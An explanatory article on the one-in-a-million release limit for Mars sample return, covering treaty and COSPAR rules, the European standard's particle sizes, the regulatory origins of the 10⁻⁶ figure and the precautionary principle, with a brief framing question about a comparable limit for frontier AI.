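# Near-zero release standards for Mars sample return, and whether AI could be held to one

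## What is back contamination, and why is Mars the hard case?

Back contamination, also called backward contamination, is the release of material from another world into Earth's environment. Forward contamination is the transfer of Earth organisms to another world. Space agencies handle both under the name planetary protection. Forward contamination mainly threatens science, because a microbe carried from Earth could later be mistaken for alien life. Back contamination threatens, at least in principle, people and ecosystems on Earth.

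The rock that space agencies most want to bring to Earth is from Mars, and nobody knows whether it could carry anything alive. Under the European rule for such samples, the chance that one unsterilised Martian particle escapes must be no more than one in a million, which engineers write as 10⁻⁶. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so a design that achieves 10⁻⁵ has a one in 100,000 chance of a release, ten times the limit.

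The rule turns a near-zero tolerance for disaster into a number that a reviewer can check a design against. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) has no such agreed limit, and the Mars case shows what writing one would involve.

### The treaty duty and the COSPAR categories

The legal duty comes from Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the basic agreement on what states may do in space. The text, reprinted in *Article IX* (2023) by the American Branch of the International Law Association, requires states to explore the Moon and other celestial bodies in a way that avoids "their harmful contamination" and "adverse changes in the environment of the Earth" from bringing in extraterrestrial matter. States must adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary. The treaty does not define "harmful", "adverse" or "appropriate", and it sets no acceptable probability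 of contamination. A government could therefore read it as requiring very heavy precautions or rather light ones.

The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, fills the gap with a policy on planetary protection. COSPAR describes the policy as a voluntary standard with no legal force, and as the only international mechanism that answers Article IX's call for appropriate measures. It is maintained by a panel of space agencies' appointees and independent scientists in roughly equal numbers. The policy aims to keep missions from compromising research into the origin of life and to protect Earth from whatever a returning spacecraft carries. A mission's engineers decide how to meet the requirements, and a national or international authority then certifies that they have done so. The panel endorsed the current edition on 6 October 2025, according to COSPAR (2026),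 and COSPAR's Bureau approved it a month later. The policy also covers private companies. Since a 2024 rewrite, its preamble has cited the treaty's Article VI, which covers states' responsibility for what non-governmental operators do in space (COSPAR, 2024).

The policy sorts missions into five categories by where they go and what they do there. Categories I and II cover destinations where contamination would matter little to the search for life. For Mars, closer contact puts a mission in a higher category, with flybys and orbiters in Category III and landers in Category IV, according to SpaceDaily's *The role of the COSPAR Panel on Planetary Protection*. The policy treats icy moons such as Jupiter's Europa and Saturn's Enceladus similarly.

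Category V covers every mission that returns to Earth. COSPAR (2025) classes a return as "unrestricted" if scientific opinion deems the body visited to have no indigenous life, and as "restricted" otherwise, so a body is restricted if scientists are unsure. Unrestricted missions have planetary protection duties only on the outbound trip. Restricted missions face what COSPAR (2021) called the "highest degree of concern". A destructive impact at Earth is absolutely prohibited, and everything the mission brings back must stay contained or be sterilised. The same text also protects the Moon, because contaminating it would end free travel between the Moon and Earth.

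### Why Mars is harder than the Moon or an asteroid

NASA, the US space agency, quarantined the first Apollo crews and their rocks but stopped the practice after the samples proved lifeless, and COSPAR now places no technical constraints on bringing back material from the Moon. Scientists are similarly comfortable with many asteroids. COSPAR even gives the moons of Mars as an example of unrestricted return, and a Japanese mission to one of them, Phobos, is already on its way, as Live Science reports in *World's first round-trip mission to Mars has launched*. Mars itself has not been cleared, because scientists have found no life there but have not ruled it out.

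The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, has examined this doubt most fully. It studied the question for NASA in 1997 and replaced that study in 2009 with *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Mars Sample Return Missions*. In between, orbiters, landers and work on Martian meteorites had strengthened the case that habitable environments were once widespread on Mars. The 2009 committee also thought that habitable places might exist today, briefly at the surface or more stably underground.

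Meanwhile, biologists had found species on Earth that survive radiation, deep cold, high salinity and repeated drying of the kinds that occur on Mars today. They had also found communities of organisms deep underground that live on inorganic sources of energy and do not need sunlight. Some microbes seemed able to stay viable for very long periods inside ice or salt deposits. These findings removed several reasons for ruling out life on Mars, though they are not evidence that it exists.

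NASA's 2022 fact sheet, *The Safety of Mars Sample Return*, explains why the risk is thought to be low. The Perseverance rover takes samples from the top few inches of the Martian surface, which is so dry and heavily irradiated that conditions there would sterilise all known active biology. Martian rocks also already fall to Earth as meteorites, with no observed harm. Expert panels had therefore judged a biological hazard in samples from such places extremely unlikely.

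Both arguments have force, but neither settles the question. The first is only about known, active biology, so it doesn't cover the long-dormant microbes. The meteorite argument is weaker than it looks. The 2009 committee pointed out that nobody knows whether an organism could survive being blasted off Mars, crossing space and hitting Earth, and that present evidence can't show whether past arrivals did damage. A microbe would also have a much gentler trip in a spacecraft, sealed in a tube inside a shielded capsule, than in a meteorite. The lack of known harm from meteorites is therefore some reassurance about Martian rock in general, but less about rock that engineers have carefully kept pristine.

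Scientists want these particular samples because they may contain evidence of ancient microbial life (Anderson, 2026, *Mars Sample Return*). Such evidence is not a living organism, but the qualities that make a rock worth fetching don't make it easy to declare lifeless in advance.

National Research Council committees in 1997 and 2009 agreed that if Martian material escaped, the danger would come mainly from anything that could reproduce, rather than from toxins. A toxin from a few grams of rock would be diluted to a negligible concentration, but an organism that found suitable conditions would multiply, so it would matter little whether one particle or a thousand had escaped. The committees considered two outcomes, infectious disease and ecological damage. For both, the 2009 committee repeated the 1997 finding that the potential for large-scale harm "appears to be low, but is not demonstrably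 zero".

This is a judgement by experts, not a measurement, and the committee attached no number to "low". The chance that a sample contains something alive is separate from the chance that a Martian organism, once loose, would do widespread harm. The committee thought life in a sample had become more plausible since 1997, but the verdict on widespread harm had not changed in twelve years. It described its recommendation of strict containment as a deliberate decision to be conservative, not a sign that it expected trouble. It advised that samples "should be contained and treated as though potentially hazardous until proven otherwise".

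The committee listed research that could reduce the uncertainty, such as further exploration on Mars and more work on meteorites. But by far the best evidence about whether Martian rock is safe would come from studying it in a good laboratory, so people have to decide how strictly to contain the rock before they have that evidence.

### From a tube on Mars to a laboratory on Earth

NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) spent years designing a joint campaign to fetch the samples. It will not fly in that form, but the design is still a good guide to where Martian material could escape. The engineers aimed at "breaking the chain" of contact with Mars, which meant that nothing that had touched the planet should reach Earth unless they had sealed it in or sterilised it.

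The first concern is dust on the outside of the hardware, more than the rock inside the sample tubes. Perseverance, which landed in Jezero Crater in 2021, seals its samples in tubes. It carries some of them and has left others on the ground. A lander was to collect the tubes and load them into a container about the size of a volleyball. Any dust on the container's outer surface would travel with it, so NASA planned to keep the container in an enclosure that opened only to admit tubes. A small rocket, the Mars Ascent Vehicle, would then have put the container into orbit around Mars.

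The seven-tonne spacecraft described in ESA's *Earth Return Orbiter* would have caught the sample container in Mars orbit, making the first rendezvous in orbit around another planet. NASA equipment on board would have sealed the container inside a vessel. The seam was the weak spot because dust could get trapped in it as the lid closed, contaminating the seam and possibly causing a leak. NASA planned to heat the seam until any proteins in the dust broke down. The equipment would then have moved the vessel into a clean chamber, sealed it inside a second vessel and placed both in the entry capsule.

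Confirming that a seal has held is a separate problem. The 1997 study called for the mission to verify and monitor the seal throughout the journey. The 2009 committee found this too prescriptive, because earlier mission studies had struggled with how to verify a seal, and suggested that the money might be better spent on extra seals.

The orbiter itself could carry Martian dust to Earth, since parts of it would have handled the container before it was sealed. The plan was to discard much of the capture equipment before leaving Mars orbit, and to send the orbiter into a permanent orbit around the Sun after it delivered the capsule. A shield would have protected the capsule against micrometeoroid punctures during the two-year trip home. Navigators would also have kept the spacecraft on a course that missed Earth until a few days before arrival. If it failed on the way, it would have flown past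 Earth, and controllers could have used what they had learned during the flight to decide whether to go ahead. The orbiter was to release the capsule three days before arrival.

Entry and landing would have put the most violent loads on the containers. The capsule would have met the atmosphere at nearly 27,000 miles per hour (about 43,000 km/h) and undergone almost 125 times the force of gravity as it slowed to 90 miles per hour (about 145 km/h) before hitting the ground. It had no parachute, which removed the risk of one failing but made every landing hard. Material could have escaped at this stage if the capsule had broken up in the air or if the impact had cracked both vessels.

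After that the risks become more familiar. A recovery team would have wrapped the capsule in further layers, as a hazardous-materials team would, and taken it to a receiving facility built like the laboratories that study dangerous infections. Material could escape through a transport accident, a fault in the building, or a mistaken finding that the samples were safe. The 2009 committee warned that any organisms might be spread very unevenly through a rock, even at microscopic scales, so a clean result from one portion might not hold for another. It also found that no existing facility could both contain the samples and protect them from contamination from Earth, and it wanted one fully operating at least two years before any samples arrived.

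### The state of the missions in late 2026

In 2022 NASA expected to have the samples on Earth in 2033. In September 2023 an independent review called the budget and schedule "unrealistic". The estimated cost then reached about $11 billion, with samples arriving in 2040 (David 2026, *NASA's New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed*). NASA judged the design "too expensive" and the date "unacceptably too long" (Physics World, *NASA demands new designs for cost-hit Mars Sample Return mission*). The agency received 11 studies of alternatives, and according to a later appraisal, a return was feasible as early as 2035 for about $8 billion.

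That did not save the programme. In January 2025, NASA's outgoing administrator left the choice of design to the incoming Trump administration, which then asked Congress to cancel the programme. Congress agreed. David quotes the text that accompanied the 2026 spending bill, which "does not support the existing Mars Sample Return (MSR) program" and gives $110 million to a more general line for future Mars missions. The bill became law on 23 January 2026, according to the National Academies' *2026 CJS Summary and Hidden Gems*.

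ESA's exploration director, Daniel Neuenschwander, said that month that the agency could not afford a full sample return by itself, Payload reported. After ESA's Council met on 18 and 19 March, he said that member states had asked to cancel the Earth Return Orbiter, for which ESA had given Airbus a €491 million contract in 2020. European Spaceflight's *ESA Member States Call for Cancellation of Earth Return Orbiter* adds that ESA was discussing with Airbus what technology it could reuse. On 15 December, ESA will ask its members to redirect €260 million, freed in three exploration programmes by US decisions, to crew transport and the Moon, according to Parsonson (2026) in *ESA to Redirect €260M From Existing Programmes to Fund New Exploration Projects*.

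NASA, though, has not given up on retrieving the tubes. In January 2027 a team will begin a study called the Perseverance Sample Retrieval Architecture. Smith (2026) reports in *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* that the team will spend a year studying past lessons, industry's current abilities and other approaches, including whether NASA can remove some of the mission's constraints. The team aims to have a high-level design and recommendations by the end of 2027, and David says the final report is due the following winter. Until then, neither agency will have a settled design to assess against 10⁻⁶. The first Martian samples to reach Earth may well be Chinese, since China plans to launch its Tianwen-3 mission in 2028 and return samples in 2031.

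## What exactly does the one-in-a-million rule require?

The one-in-a-million limit remains in force in Europe, even though ESA has no settled mission to apply it to. It is in clause 5.3.2.3 of ECSS-U-ST-20C, a planetary protection standard dated 1 August 2019. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) writes common technical standards for European space projects. The *ESA Planetary Protection Requirements Compliance Verification Handbook* (Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich, 2026) reprints the clause and explains how ESA applies it.

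### The text of the requirement

The clause sets six requirements for a Mars sample return mission:

- On the way to Mars, the mission must follow a separate set of rules on forward contamination.
- Engineers must class the release of unsterilised Martian material, or of hardware exposed to it, as "catastrophic".
- They must give every safety-critical function the highest level of criticality.
- The probability that a single unsterilised Martian particle, 0.01 micrometres (μm) or more in diameter, gets into Earth's environment must be no more than 10⁻⁶ for the first 100 years after launch from Mars.
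- Engineers must carry out a quantitative probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a calculation that lists the sequences of failures leading to a release and combines their probabilities.
- No unsterilised material may leave containment unless the responsible planetary protection authority approves.

"Catastrophic" is a category from ECSS's general safety standard. According to a note in the clause, nobody expects a catastrophe. ECSS chose the category under the precautionary principle, the policy of acting against a serious possible harm before scientists know whether it is real.

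The label still has practical consequences. For ESA's Earth Return Orbiter, engineers generally had to show that a release would require at least three independent failures, and a low calculated probability alone would not have been enough.

### What the number counts

The one-in-a-million figure refers to the probability that at least one particle gets out. A single speck of dust and a burst sample tube would each count as one release. "Particle" also covers hardware exposed to Martian material, so a fragment of a dusty orbiter would count even if every sample tube stayed sealed.

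The limit is a total for the whole century. It averages one in 100 million per year, though the danger would be uneven because the most violent moments come at entry and landing. The long period matters most for hardware that stays in space. After delivering the capsule, ESA's orbiter was to stay clear of Earth for at least 100 years. If it had hit Earth in year 60, that would have counted as a release, because ESA gave no credit for any sterilising effect of years in space. Read literally, the limit also covers decades of storage in a laboratory, but it ends after 100 years.

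The limit applies to each mission separately, so ten missions that each just met it would together have about a one in 100,000 chance of a release.

The clause also doesn't explain how partners should share the allowed risk. NASA and ESA divided their joint campaign into four hazards and made ESA responsible for one, the danger that the orbiter would accidentally enter the Earth–Moon system. ESA assessed the orbiter alone against the full one-in-a-million limit. If NASA had applied the same limit to each of its three hazards, the total risk could have reached four in a million. Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich want safety reviews to cover a campaign from end to end, which would catch this kind of problem.

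The one-in-a-million limit applies to the probability of a release, not to the probability of harm or the number of deaths. ECSS took its values from *Mars Sample Return backward contamination*, a 2012 study by the European Science Foundation (ESF), an association of research funders and academies. According to the study, a released organism would harm the environment only if it survived in conditions very unlike those on Mars, replicated, spread, and then caused disease or disrupted an ecosystem, for example by crowding out Earth species. Because it covers only the release, ESF calls the limit a "level of assurance", meaning the required confidence that no release occurs, and distinguishes this from an acceptable level of risk.

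The two are linked by a simple multiplication:

probability of harm = probability of release × probability of harm if there is a release

ESF illustrates this with Ulysses, a NASA–ESA solar probe that carried plutonium. Reviewers calculated that a release of the plutonium would add at most 1.5 in a million to a person's lifetime cancer risk. The chance of a release was below one in 100,000, so the overall added risk was about 1.5 in 100 billion.

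For Mars, nobody knows how likely a release would be to cause harm. Even if harm were certain, a mission that actually met the limit would keep the chance of a harmful release to one in a million or less. If most releases would be harmless, as experts believe, the chance is lower, but nobody knows by how much.

### Why the particle size fell from 0.2 to 0.01 μm

Both the particle size and the probability go back to a NASA letter of June 1999, when John Rummel, then NASA's planetary protection officer, was drafting requirements for a possible mission with the French space agency. His draft required the chance of releasing a particle of 0.2 μm or more to be less than one in a million, and the number in the European standard comes from that draft.

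The rule specifies a particle size instead of requiring a gas-tight seal, which ESF explains would have been much harder to build and monitor. Sensors are often less reliable than what they monitor, and during entry there would be almost no time to work out whether the seal or the sensor had failed.

Rummel took 0.2 μm from ordinary laboratory practice, where it was the size of the smallest organism that microbiologists expected to have to filter from air or a liquid to sterilize it. A National Research Council workshop, whose report was published the same year, gave the figure some theoretical support by estimating the lower size limit for life as we know it at about 0.25 μm, give or take 0.05. A cell needs room for its DNA and the machinery that makes proteins, and a cell only 0.05 μm across could hold about eight genes.

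In June 2011 ESA asked ESF to look at the requirement again. ESF's group of 12 experts, which included Rummel, concluded that 0.2 μm was out of date because microbiologists had found several smaller cells. Some bacteria from 120,000-year-old Greenland ice had passed through a 0.1 μm filter and grown in the laboratory.

Small cells alone would have justified only a modest cut. ESF made a much larger one mainly because it decided to count viruses and gene transfer agents as well. Gene transfer agents are virus-like particles that pick up random pieces of a microbe's DNA and carry them to other microbes, sometimes unrelated ones. ESF reasoned that if Mars had Earth-like life, it would probably have viruses too, and nobody could rule out that these would interact with Earth organisms.

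| Object or limit | Diameter (μm) |
|---|---|
| Limit in the 1999 draft | 0.2 |
| *Pelagibacter ubique*, a free-living ocean bacterium | 0.12–0.2 |
| Smallest *Mycoplasma*, bacteria that live in a host | 0.1–0.2 |
| Largest size ESF would tolerate | 0.05 |
| Gene transfer agents | 0.03–0.08 |
| Porcine circovirus type 2, the smallest virus observed | 0.017 |
| Present limit | 0.01 |

One passage in the study's closing recommendations gives the circovirus's size as 0.17 μm. This looks like a misplaced decimal point, since the study's chapter on viruses gives 17 nanometres, or 0.017 μm. At 0.17 μm, the smallest known virus would be as wide as some bacteria, and there would have been little reason to go as low as 0.01 μm.

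The new limit is a little over half the diameter of that virus and a third that of the smallest gene transfer agent. It is also one-twentieth of the old limit, so the smallest particle engineers must contain now has 1/8,000 of its former volume.

ESF called the risk from viruses "far lower and almost negligible" compared with the already low risk from cells, because a virus cannot reproduce without a host. A Martian virus would have to infect Earth cells to which it had never adapted, or arrive with a living Martian host. The strictest part of the size limit is therefore meant for viruses, the least likely hazard.

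This may be why the standard is partly negotiable. If a team cannot meet 0.01 μm without lowering the overall level of assurance, a particle of up to 0.05 μm is "potentially tolerable". The team must show that this is the smallest size it can achieve at reasonable cost, an approach known as best available technique (BAT), and independent reviewers must examine the case.

### Is a larger particle ever acceptable?

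ESF was much stricter about particles larger than 0.05 μm, which might contain a living cell. It wrote that releasing even one is "not acceptable under any circumstance". But the 10⁻⁶ limit covers every particle of 0.01 μm or more, so it permits a chance of up to one in a million that one of these larger particles escapes.

Taken literally, these two statements conflict. Engineers cannot reduce the chance of a broken container to zero, so a literal ban would rule out the mission that ESF was trying to set conditions for.

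The most sensible reading is that 0.05 μm limits the size of particle a design may let through, while 10⁻⁶ limits the chance of an accidental release. ESF asks reviewers to look at the largest particle that might escape "as planned from design", which supports this reading. If a seal let through particles of up to 0.03 μm when working properly, reviewers could accept it, provided nothing better was available at a reasonable cost. If it let through particles of 0.06 μm in normal use, they would have to reject it. If it held everything back unless it broke, but a break could release particles of any size, they would have to judge whether the chance of a break was low enough.

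ECSS avoided the problem by leaving out the sentence about "any circumstance" and keeping only the conditional allowance up to 0.05 μm, but the absolute language has since come back. *2025 ESF MSR study* (Stoll, 2026) reports that ESF, which reviewed the limit again in 2025, calls 0.05 μm the "zero-release threshold". Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich repeat the phrase, which is unfortunate because no mission can demonstrate a zero chance of release. The two sizes are also easy to mix up. Stoll's summary of the 2012 study gives its containment threshold as 0.05 μm, although the requirement he quotes has 0.01 μm.

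### What the 2025 review kept

An ESA safety panel prompted the review when it examined the orbiter's plans in 2023 and found that the 2012 study needed updating. ESF had to decide whether the requirement was still adequate and how dangerous the particular samples in the NASA–ESA campaign might be.

It found the requirement adequate and kept both particle sizes and the probability. But Stoll reports that it described one in a million as "a practical convention". It also recommended research into whether recent pandemics had changed how much risk the public would accept.

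The review justified the particle size somewhat differently. An organism might well travel on a larger grain of dust, so ESF no longer wanted people to think of the threshold only as the size of an organism. It advised engineers to focus on the grains that could carry one, since these determine how the material moves through air and how well a filter catches it. It suggested JCVI-syn3.0, a laboratory-made bacterium with very few genes, as a reference for the smallest possible living cell.

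According to the review, the mission was very unlikely to collect living organisms, because the campaign had no deep drill to reach material shielded from cosmic radiation, and harmful contamination from Martian dust was even less likely. But the review could not exclude ancient or dormant life, and it recommended no relaxation of the requirements.

Earlier committees were reassured that no microbe from an extreme environment on Earth was known to cause disease in humans. The 2025 review also argued for weakening that assumption, because such microbes could still endanger people with weak immune systems.

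If scientists confirm a sign of life on Mars before the samples come back, the review calls for immediately re-evaluating the probability framework, and perhaps for more sterilisation and containment. But evidence that these samples were safer than most did not loosen the limit. That makes sense for a rule about release, because a container is equally likely to leak whether or not anything inside it is alive.

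Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich expect ESA to use the same one in a million for restricted returns from other places, such as Europa or Enceladus.

### What NASA and COSPAR ask for

NASA's current rules are in a directive, NPR 8715.24, and a technical standard, NASA-STD-8719.27. A handbook gives guidance on both (Cowing, *NASA Planetary Protection Handbook*, 2026).

NASA's handbook (2024) gives no release probability in its introduction to backward contamination. It lists controls that a mission may use, including sterilisation, containment and a safety assessment of the samples. It calls adequately assessing the risk and finding the best way to reduce it perhaps one of the most important tasks for a sample return mission. This is closer to arguing a case based on risk than to setting a fixed limit, but the introduction leaves open whether the directive or the standard sets a numerical limit.

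NASA's list of possible hazards also extends beyond cells, viruses and gene transfer agents to prions, which are infectious proteins, and plasmids, which are small pieces of DNA that microbes can exchange.

COSPAR's policy (2026) gives neither a release probability nor a particle size for restricted Earth return. It calls on missions to "break the chain of contact" and applies this to "all materials" that could reach the Earth–Moon system unsterilised and uncontained. The word "all" makes the aim absolute, with no stated allowance for failure. The policy also covers a wider area than the European clause, which mentions only the terrestrial environment.

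COSPAR does set numerical limits for forward contamination. The default limit is a one in 1,000 chance of contaminating a planetary body during the period set aside for biological exploration, and for icy worlds it is one in 10,000. Landers on Mars may carry no more than 300 bacterial spores per square metre on average. COSPAR's policy is therefore more exact about protecting Mars than about protecting Earth, even though it ranks Earth's safety as the highest planetary protection priority in Mars exploration.

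COSPAR's guidelines for return missions have become less prescriptive. In 2012 they still told missions to use a verification process when closing the sample containers, and to obtain approval before launch, before leaving Mars and before committing to re-entry. The 2026 guidelines for restricted return contain neither instruction. The general approach changed with the 2024 rewrite, which NASA's *Restructured COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy Recently Released* (2024) describes as more "objectives-driven and case-assured (vs. prescriptive)". COSPAR now recommends that a mission give the authorities a reasoned argument that it will meet the objectives.

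One instruction is still very firm. A mission should abandon its samples if it has reason to think that their containment is compromised and it cannot sterilise them. If the samples are already on board, the spacecraft should not return to Earth or the Moon.

The European limit is one way to put COSPAR's aim into practice. ESA policy requires its missions to follow COSPAR's guidelines. ECSS turns those guidelines into requirements, which each ESA project tailors to its own mission. According to the clause, the reason for the limit is to break the chain of contact.

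The difference would matter for a mission whose PRA gave a probability of two in a million. The mission would fail the European requirement, but under COSPAR's wording the team could still argue that it had broken the chain of contact. A national authority would then have to decide whether the argument was good enough.

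## Why one in a million rather than zero?

COSPAR asks missions to break the chain of contact with Mars and states no acceptable chance of failure. The European rule allows a chance of one in a million, a figure that comes from NASA's 1999 draft. NASA did not derive it from anything known about Mars. The figure was already common in American regulation, where it was first used in the 1970s in place of zero, because nobody could measure zero risk.

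### A substitute for "no residue"

In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause to keep cancer-causing additives out of food. Four years later Congress made an exception for livestock drugs such as diethylstilbestrol (DES), which farmers used to make cattle grow faster. A carcinogenic drug was allowed so long as "no residue" turned up in the meat. But what counts as no residue depends on how sensitive the test is. In *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, Rodricks (2019) describes what happened at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where he was a scientist, when better tests began to find residues that older ones had missed.

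FDA had to decide how sensitive a test must be, and therefore how small a risk it could ignore. It relied on a 1961 article by Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) reconstructs how that article came about. In 1959, traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller turned up in cranberries shortly before Thanksgiving, and the government asked the National Cancer Institute how to tell which exposures were safe. Mantel, a statistician there, was working out how many laboratory animals a safety test needed. He and Bryan first had to define "safe", so they defined it as a one in 100 million chance of developing cancer. "We just pulled it out of a hat," Mantel said when asked why.

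ESF traces one in a million to a 1973 FDA notice, which introduced the idea of a risk so small that it was "essentially zero" but proposed Mantel and Bryan's figure of one in 100 million. FDA loosened that figure a hundredfold, to one in a million, in its 1977 final rule.

*The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979* collects extracts from the notices in which FDA explained its reasoning. In 1973 FDA conceded that no experiment could prove absolute safety, and it called its figure "arbitrary but conservative". In 1979 it recalled that many commenters had thought one in 100 million needlessly strict. It wanted the permitted risk to "be as high as possible" without significantly increasing cancer, so that useful drugs could stay on the market. FDA had difficulty choosing between one in a million and one in 10,000, and took the stricter figure to protect health.

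FDA chose one in a million as a compromise between two round numbers, partly because the drugs were useful. After further proposals, it wrote the number into food law in December 1987 with the *FDA "Sensitivity of the Method" final rule*. The Justice Department later concluded that the law did not support FDA's working definition of "no residue", which allowed a very small amount where Congress had asked for none. FDA's *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* proposed to delete the definition.

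### How a starting point became a limit

By 1991, American agencies were using the figure of one in a million in decisions on pesticides, incinerators and toxic waste. Kelly, a toxicology consultant, called the agencies to ask where it came from, but nobody knew. One official guessed that it was the chance of being hit by lightning, and another had assumed it just "sounded like such a nice phrase".

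The FDA meant one in a million as a level of risk below which regulators need not look further, and said explicitly that it was not a definition of acceptable risk. Other agencies nonetheless came to treat it as the most risk they should accept. Kelly compares this to a regulator who has no instrument that can tell whether a car is completely still. The regulator might reasonably count anything under one mile per hour as stationary, but that would not be a reason to set the highway speed limit at one mile per hour.

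In practice, regulators often accepted risks above one in a million. Kelly cites a study of 132 federal decisions that put the level they tolerated at about one in 10,000. She was arguing against expensive clean-ups of waste sites, and her view that the benefits rarely justify the cost is open to dispute, but her history largely matches FDA's own notices. The main difference is that she found almost no public debate over one in a million, while FDA recalled many complaints about the stricter earlier figure.

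When Rummel drafted NASA's requirement in June 1999, the number had been in official use for more than 20 years. According to ESF, this was part of its appeal, because the draft was meant to start at a level that governments and the public already widely accepted. The level was also meant to be strict enough to reveal design problems and costs early, so that people could weigh them against the benefits of having a sample.

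These are good reasons for choosing a starting figure, but they have nothing to do with how dangerous Martian material might be. In the American rules for waste sites, one in a million is a "point of departure" for discussing each site. Rummel's figure began as a similar starting point and became a limit. In 2012 ESF compared it with limits in other fields, took advice from a workshop on how people perceive risk, and kept it.

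Its defenders admit this. ESF wrote that it was "almost impossible to find a justification" for the value, but also that regulators now saw it as the "gold standard" of risk management. ESF cited Kelly for the second claim, though Kelly's whole paper is an argument that the number doesn't deserve that status. Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich repeat the phrase "gold standard" in ESA's handbook, and a page later call the threshold "a practical convention", as the 2025 review did.

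A convention can still be a good rule. Speed limits are round numbers too, and a limit that people recognise is easier to defend than one an agency has made up. But if the number is justified by other regulators' use of it, it matters whether they use it for the same purpose.

### The same number in different units

They mostly don't. The table shows some of the limits that ESF collected, with the Mars limit at the bottom.

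| Field | What the limit applies to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Animal drugs in food (FDA) | One person's chance of cancer, over a lifetime | 10⁻⁶ |
| Cleaned-up waste sites (US Environmental Protection Agency) | One person's chance of cancer, over a lifetime | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ |
| General guidance (UK Health and Safety Executive) | One person's chance of death, per year | 10⁻⁶ |
| Sterile medical items | Chance that one item carries a living microbe | 10⁻⁶ |
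| Large aircraft (Europe and US) | Catastrophe from any one type of system failure, per flight hour | 10⁻⁹ |
| Future nuclear reactors (International Atomic Energy Agency) | Large radioactive release, per reactor per year | 10⁻⁶ |
| Mars sample return | Release of one or more particles, per mission over 100 years | 10⁻⁶ |

A one in a million chance of death each year adds up to about 80 in a million over 80 years. ESF itself says the British annual figure is "hardly comparable" to FDA's, which covers a whole lifetime and counts cancers rather than deaths.

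The Mars limit is very strict compared with the nuclear target. A reactor that met the nuclear target for 100 years would have a one in 10,000 chance of a large release, which is 100 times the Mars limit. If all of the world's roughly 400 power reactors met that target for a century, the chance of at least one large release would be about 4%. The target for existing plants is ten times looser.

The aviation figure, by contrast, came from historical records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of these accidents, so European regulators decided that in new designs they should cause no more than one per ten million flight hours. The regulators then assumed, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and allowed each a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. The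 10⁻⁶ that ESF lists for aviation in its comparison is the historical accident rate, not the target for aircraft systems. The regulators could also check their assumptions against millions of flights, whereas there are no past Mars sample returns to provide a similar record.

The sterility standard is the closest match to the Mars limit. It covers any microbe, harmless or dangerous, just as the Mars limit treats dust and a living cell alike. Its number also has no deep basis. ESF quotes a guideline from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that calls the choice of one in a million "strictly arbitrary" and says it was not linked to any record of infected patients. But a factory that makes ten million items at this standard should expect about ten to be unsterile. Most would probably do no harm, and doctors could treat the patients who fell ill. The makers could learn from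 their failures, but the people running a Mars mission might not be able to if it released a dangerous organism.

Most of these limits also cap the risk to each individual. If everyone on Earth faced a one in a million lifetime risk of cancer from some chemical, about 8,000 of the world's eight billion people would develop it. That would be a serious but bounded harm. A Martian organism that could spread might harm nobody or a great many people at once.

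For nuclear accidents that would kill 100 people or more, Britain's Health and Safety Executive sets an upper limit of one in 100,000 per year and an objective of one in ten million per year. Over a century, the objective adds up to one in 100,000, so the Mars limit of one in a million is ten times stricter. But even the worst nuclear accidents do not threaten the entire world.

The comparison therefore shows that one in a million is a familiar number, and a demanding one when it applies to a whole century, but not that it is the right number for a harm with no obvious upper limit.

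### Why zero would have meant no mission

The FDA admits that nobody can prove absolute safety, and the same is true for a sample container. The drug industry has this problem with the word "sterile", which sounds absolute even though a manufacturer can only promise a probability. Sinibaldi and Zhdanovich say that most public health decisions are judgments that the likely risks are acceptably small, rather than zero.

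Sterilising everything would not reduce the chance of a release to zero either. Only leaving the rocks on Mars would do that. ESF notes that laboratories check sterilisation by trying to grow whatever is left, but only a very small portion of the microbes in a natural environment will grow in a laboratory. The methods were also designed for life based on carbon and water. If Martian life used some other chemistry, scientists might have trouble detecting it and knowing that they had killed it.

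Whether that would be the right choice depends on how one understands the precautionary principle. ESF relied on the legal scholar Richard Stewart, who had reduced the principle's many formulations to four.

The weakest version, which he calls non-preclusion, holds only that scientific uncertainty should not automatically stop a government from regulating. ESF rejected it because nobody can rule out harm to the biosphere, and because neither politicians nor the public would accept a mission without controls. The second reason is a political judgement, though a fair one. A principle that merely permits regulation also gives engineers no standard to design to.

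Under the margin-of-safety version, regulators should find the level at which an activity has no observed or predicted ill effects and keep the activity below that level. Toxicologists often set limits for chemicals this way. The method requires data on the effects of different exposures, and there are none for Martian organisms.

The prohibitory version would ban any activity with an uncertain potential for significant harm unless its supporters could show that it posed "no appreciable risk". Nobody can show this for a Mars sample, so ESF concluded that the principle would "simply lead to the cancellation" of the mission. That is true, but it doesn't show that cancellation would be wrong. ESF was asked to recommend conditions for a mission, so it assumed that a mission was worth having, and someone who thinks the science can wait has no reason to accept that assumption.

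That left the best-available-technology version, which allows such an activity if it uses the best technology to minimise the risk. ESF thought this version suited Mars sample return well. It also found that the mission met UNESCO's conditions for using the precautionary principle, including that the harm could be serious or irreversible and that the uncertainty cannot be reduced in the short term.

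Stewart himself would not have endorsed the choice. In *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, Stewart (2002) rejects the strong versions of the precautionary principle, including the one that imposes technology controls, as "conceptually unsound". He argues that uncertainty alone does not justify precaution, and that regulators should consider how much people dislike the risk of very large harms and how much could be learned before letting an activity go ahead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists related complaints by philosophers that such principles are too vague to guide action, paralyse decisions and are anti-scientific.

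Stewart's objection is weaker here than it might seem. He wants regulators to take large harms seriously, and a possible harm to the whole biosphere is exactly that kind of harm, so his own approach could easily lead to strict containment. It would put more weight on how much scientists could learn on Mars before bringing anything back to Earth.

### Best available technique, with a cap

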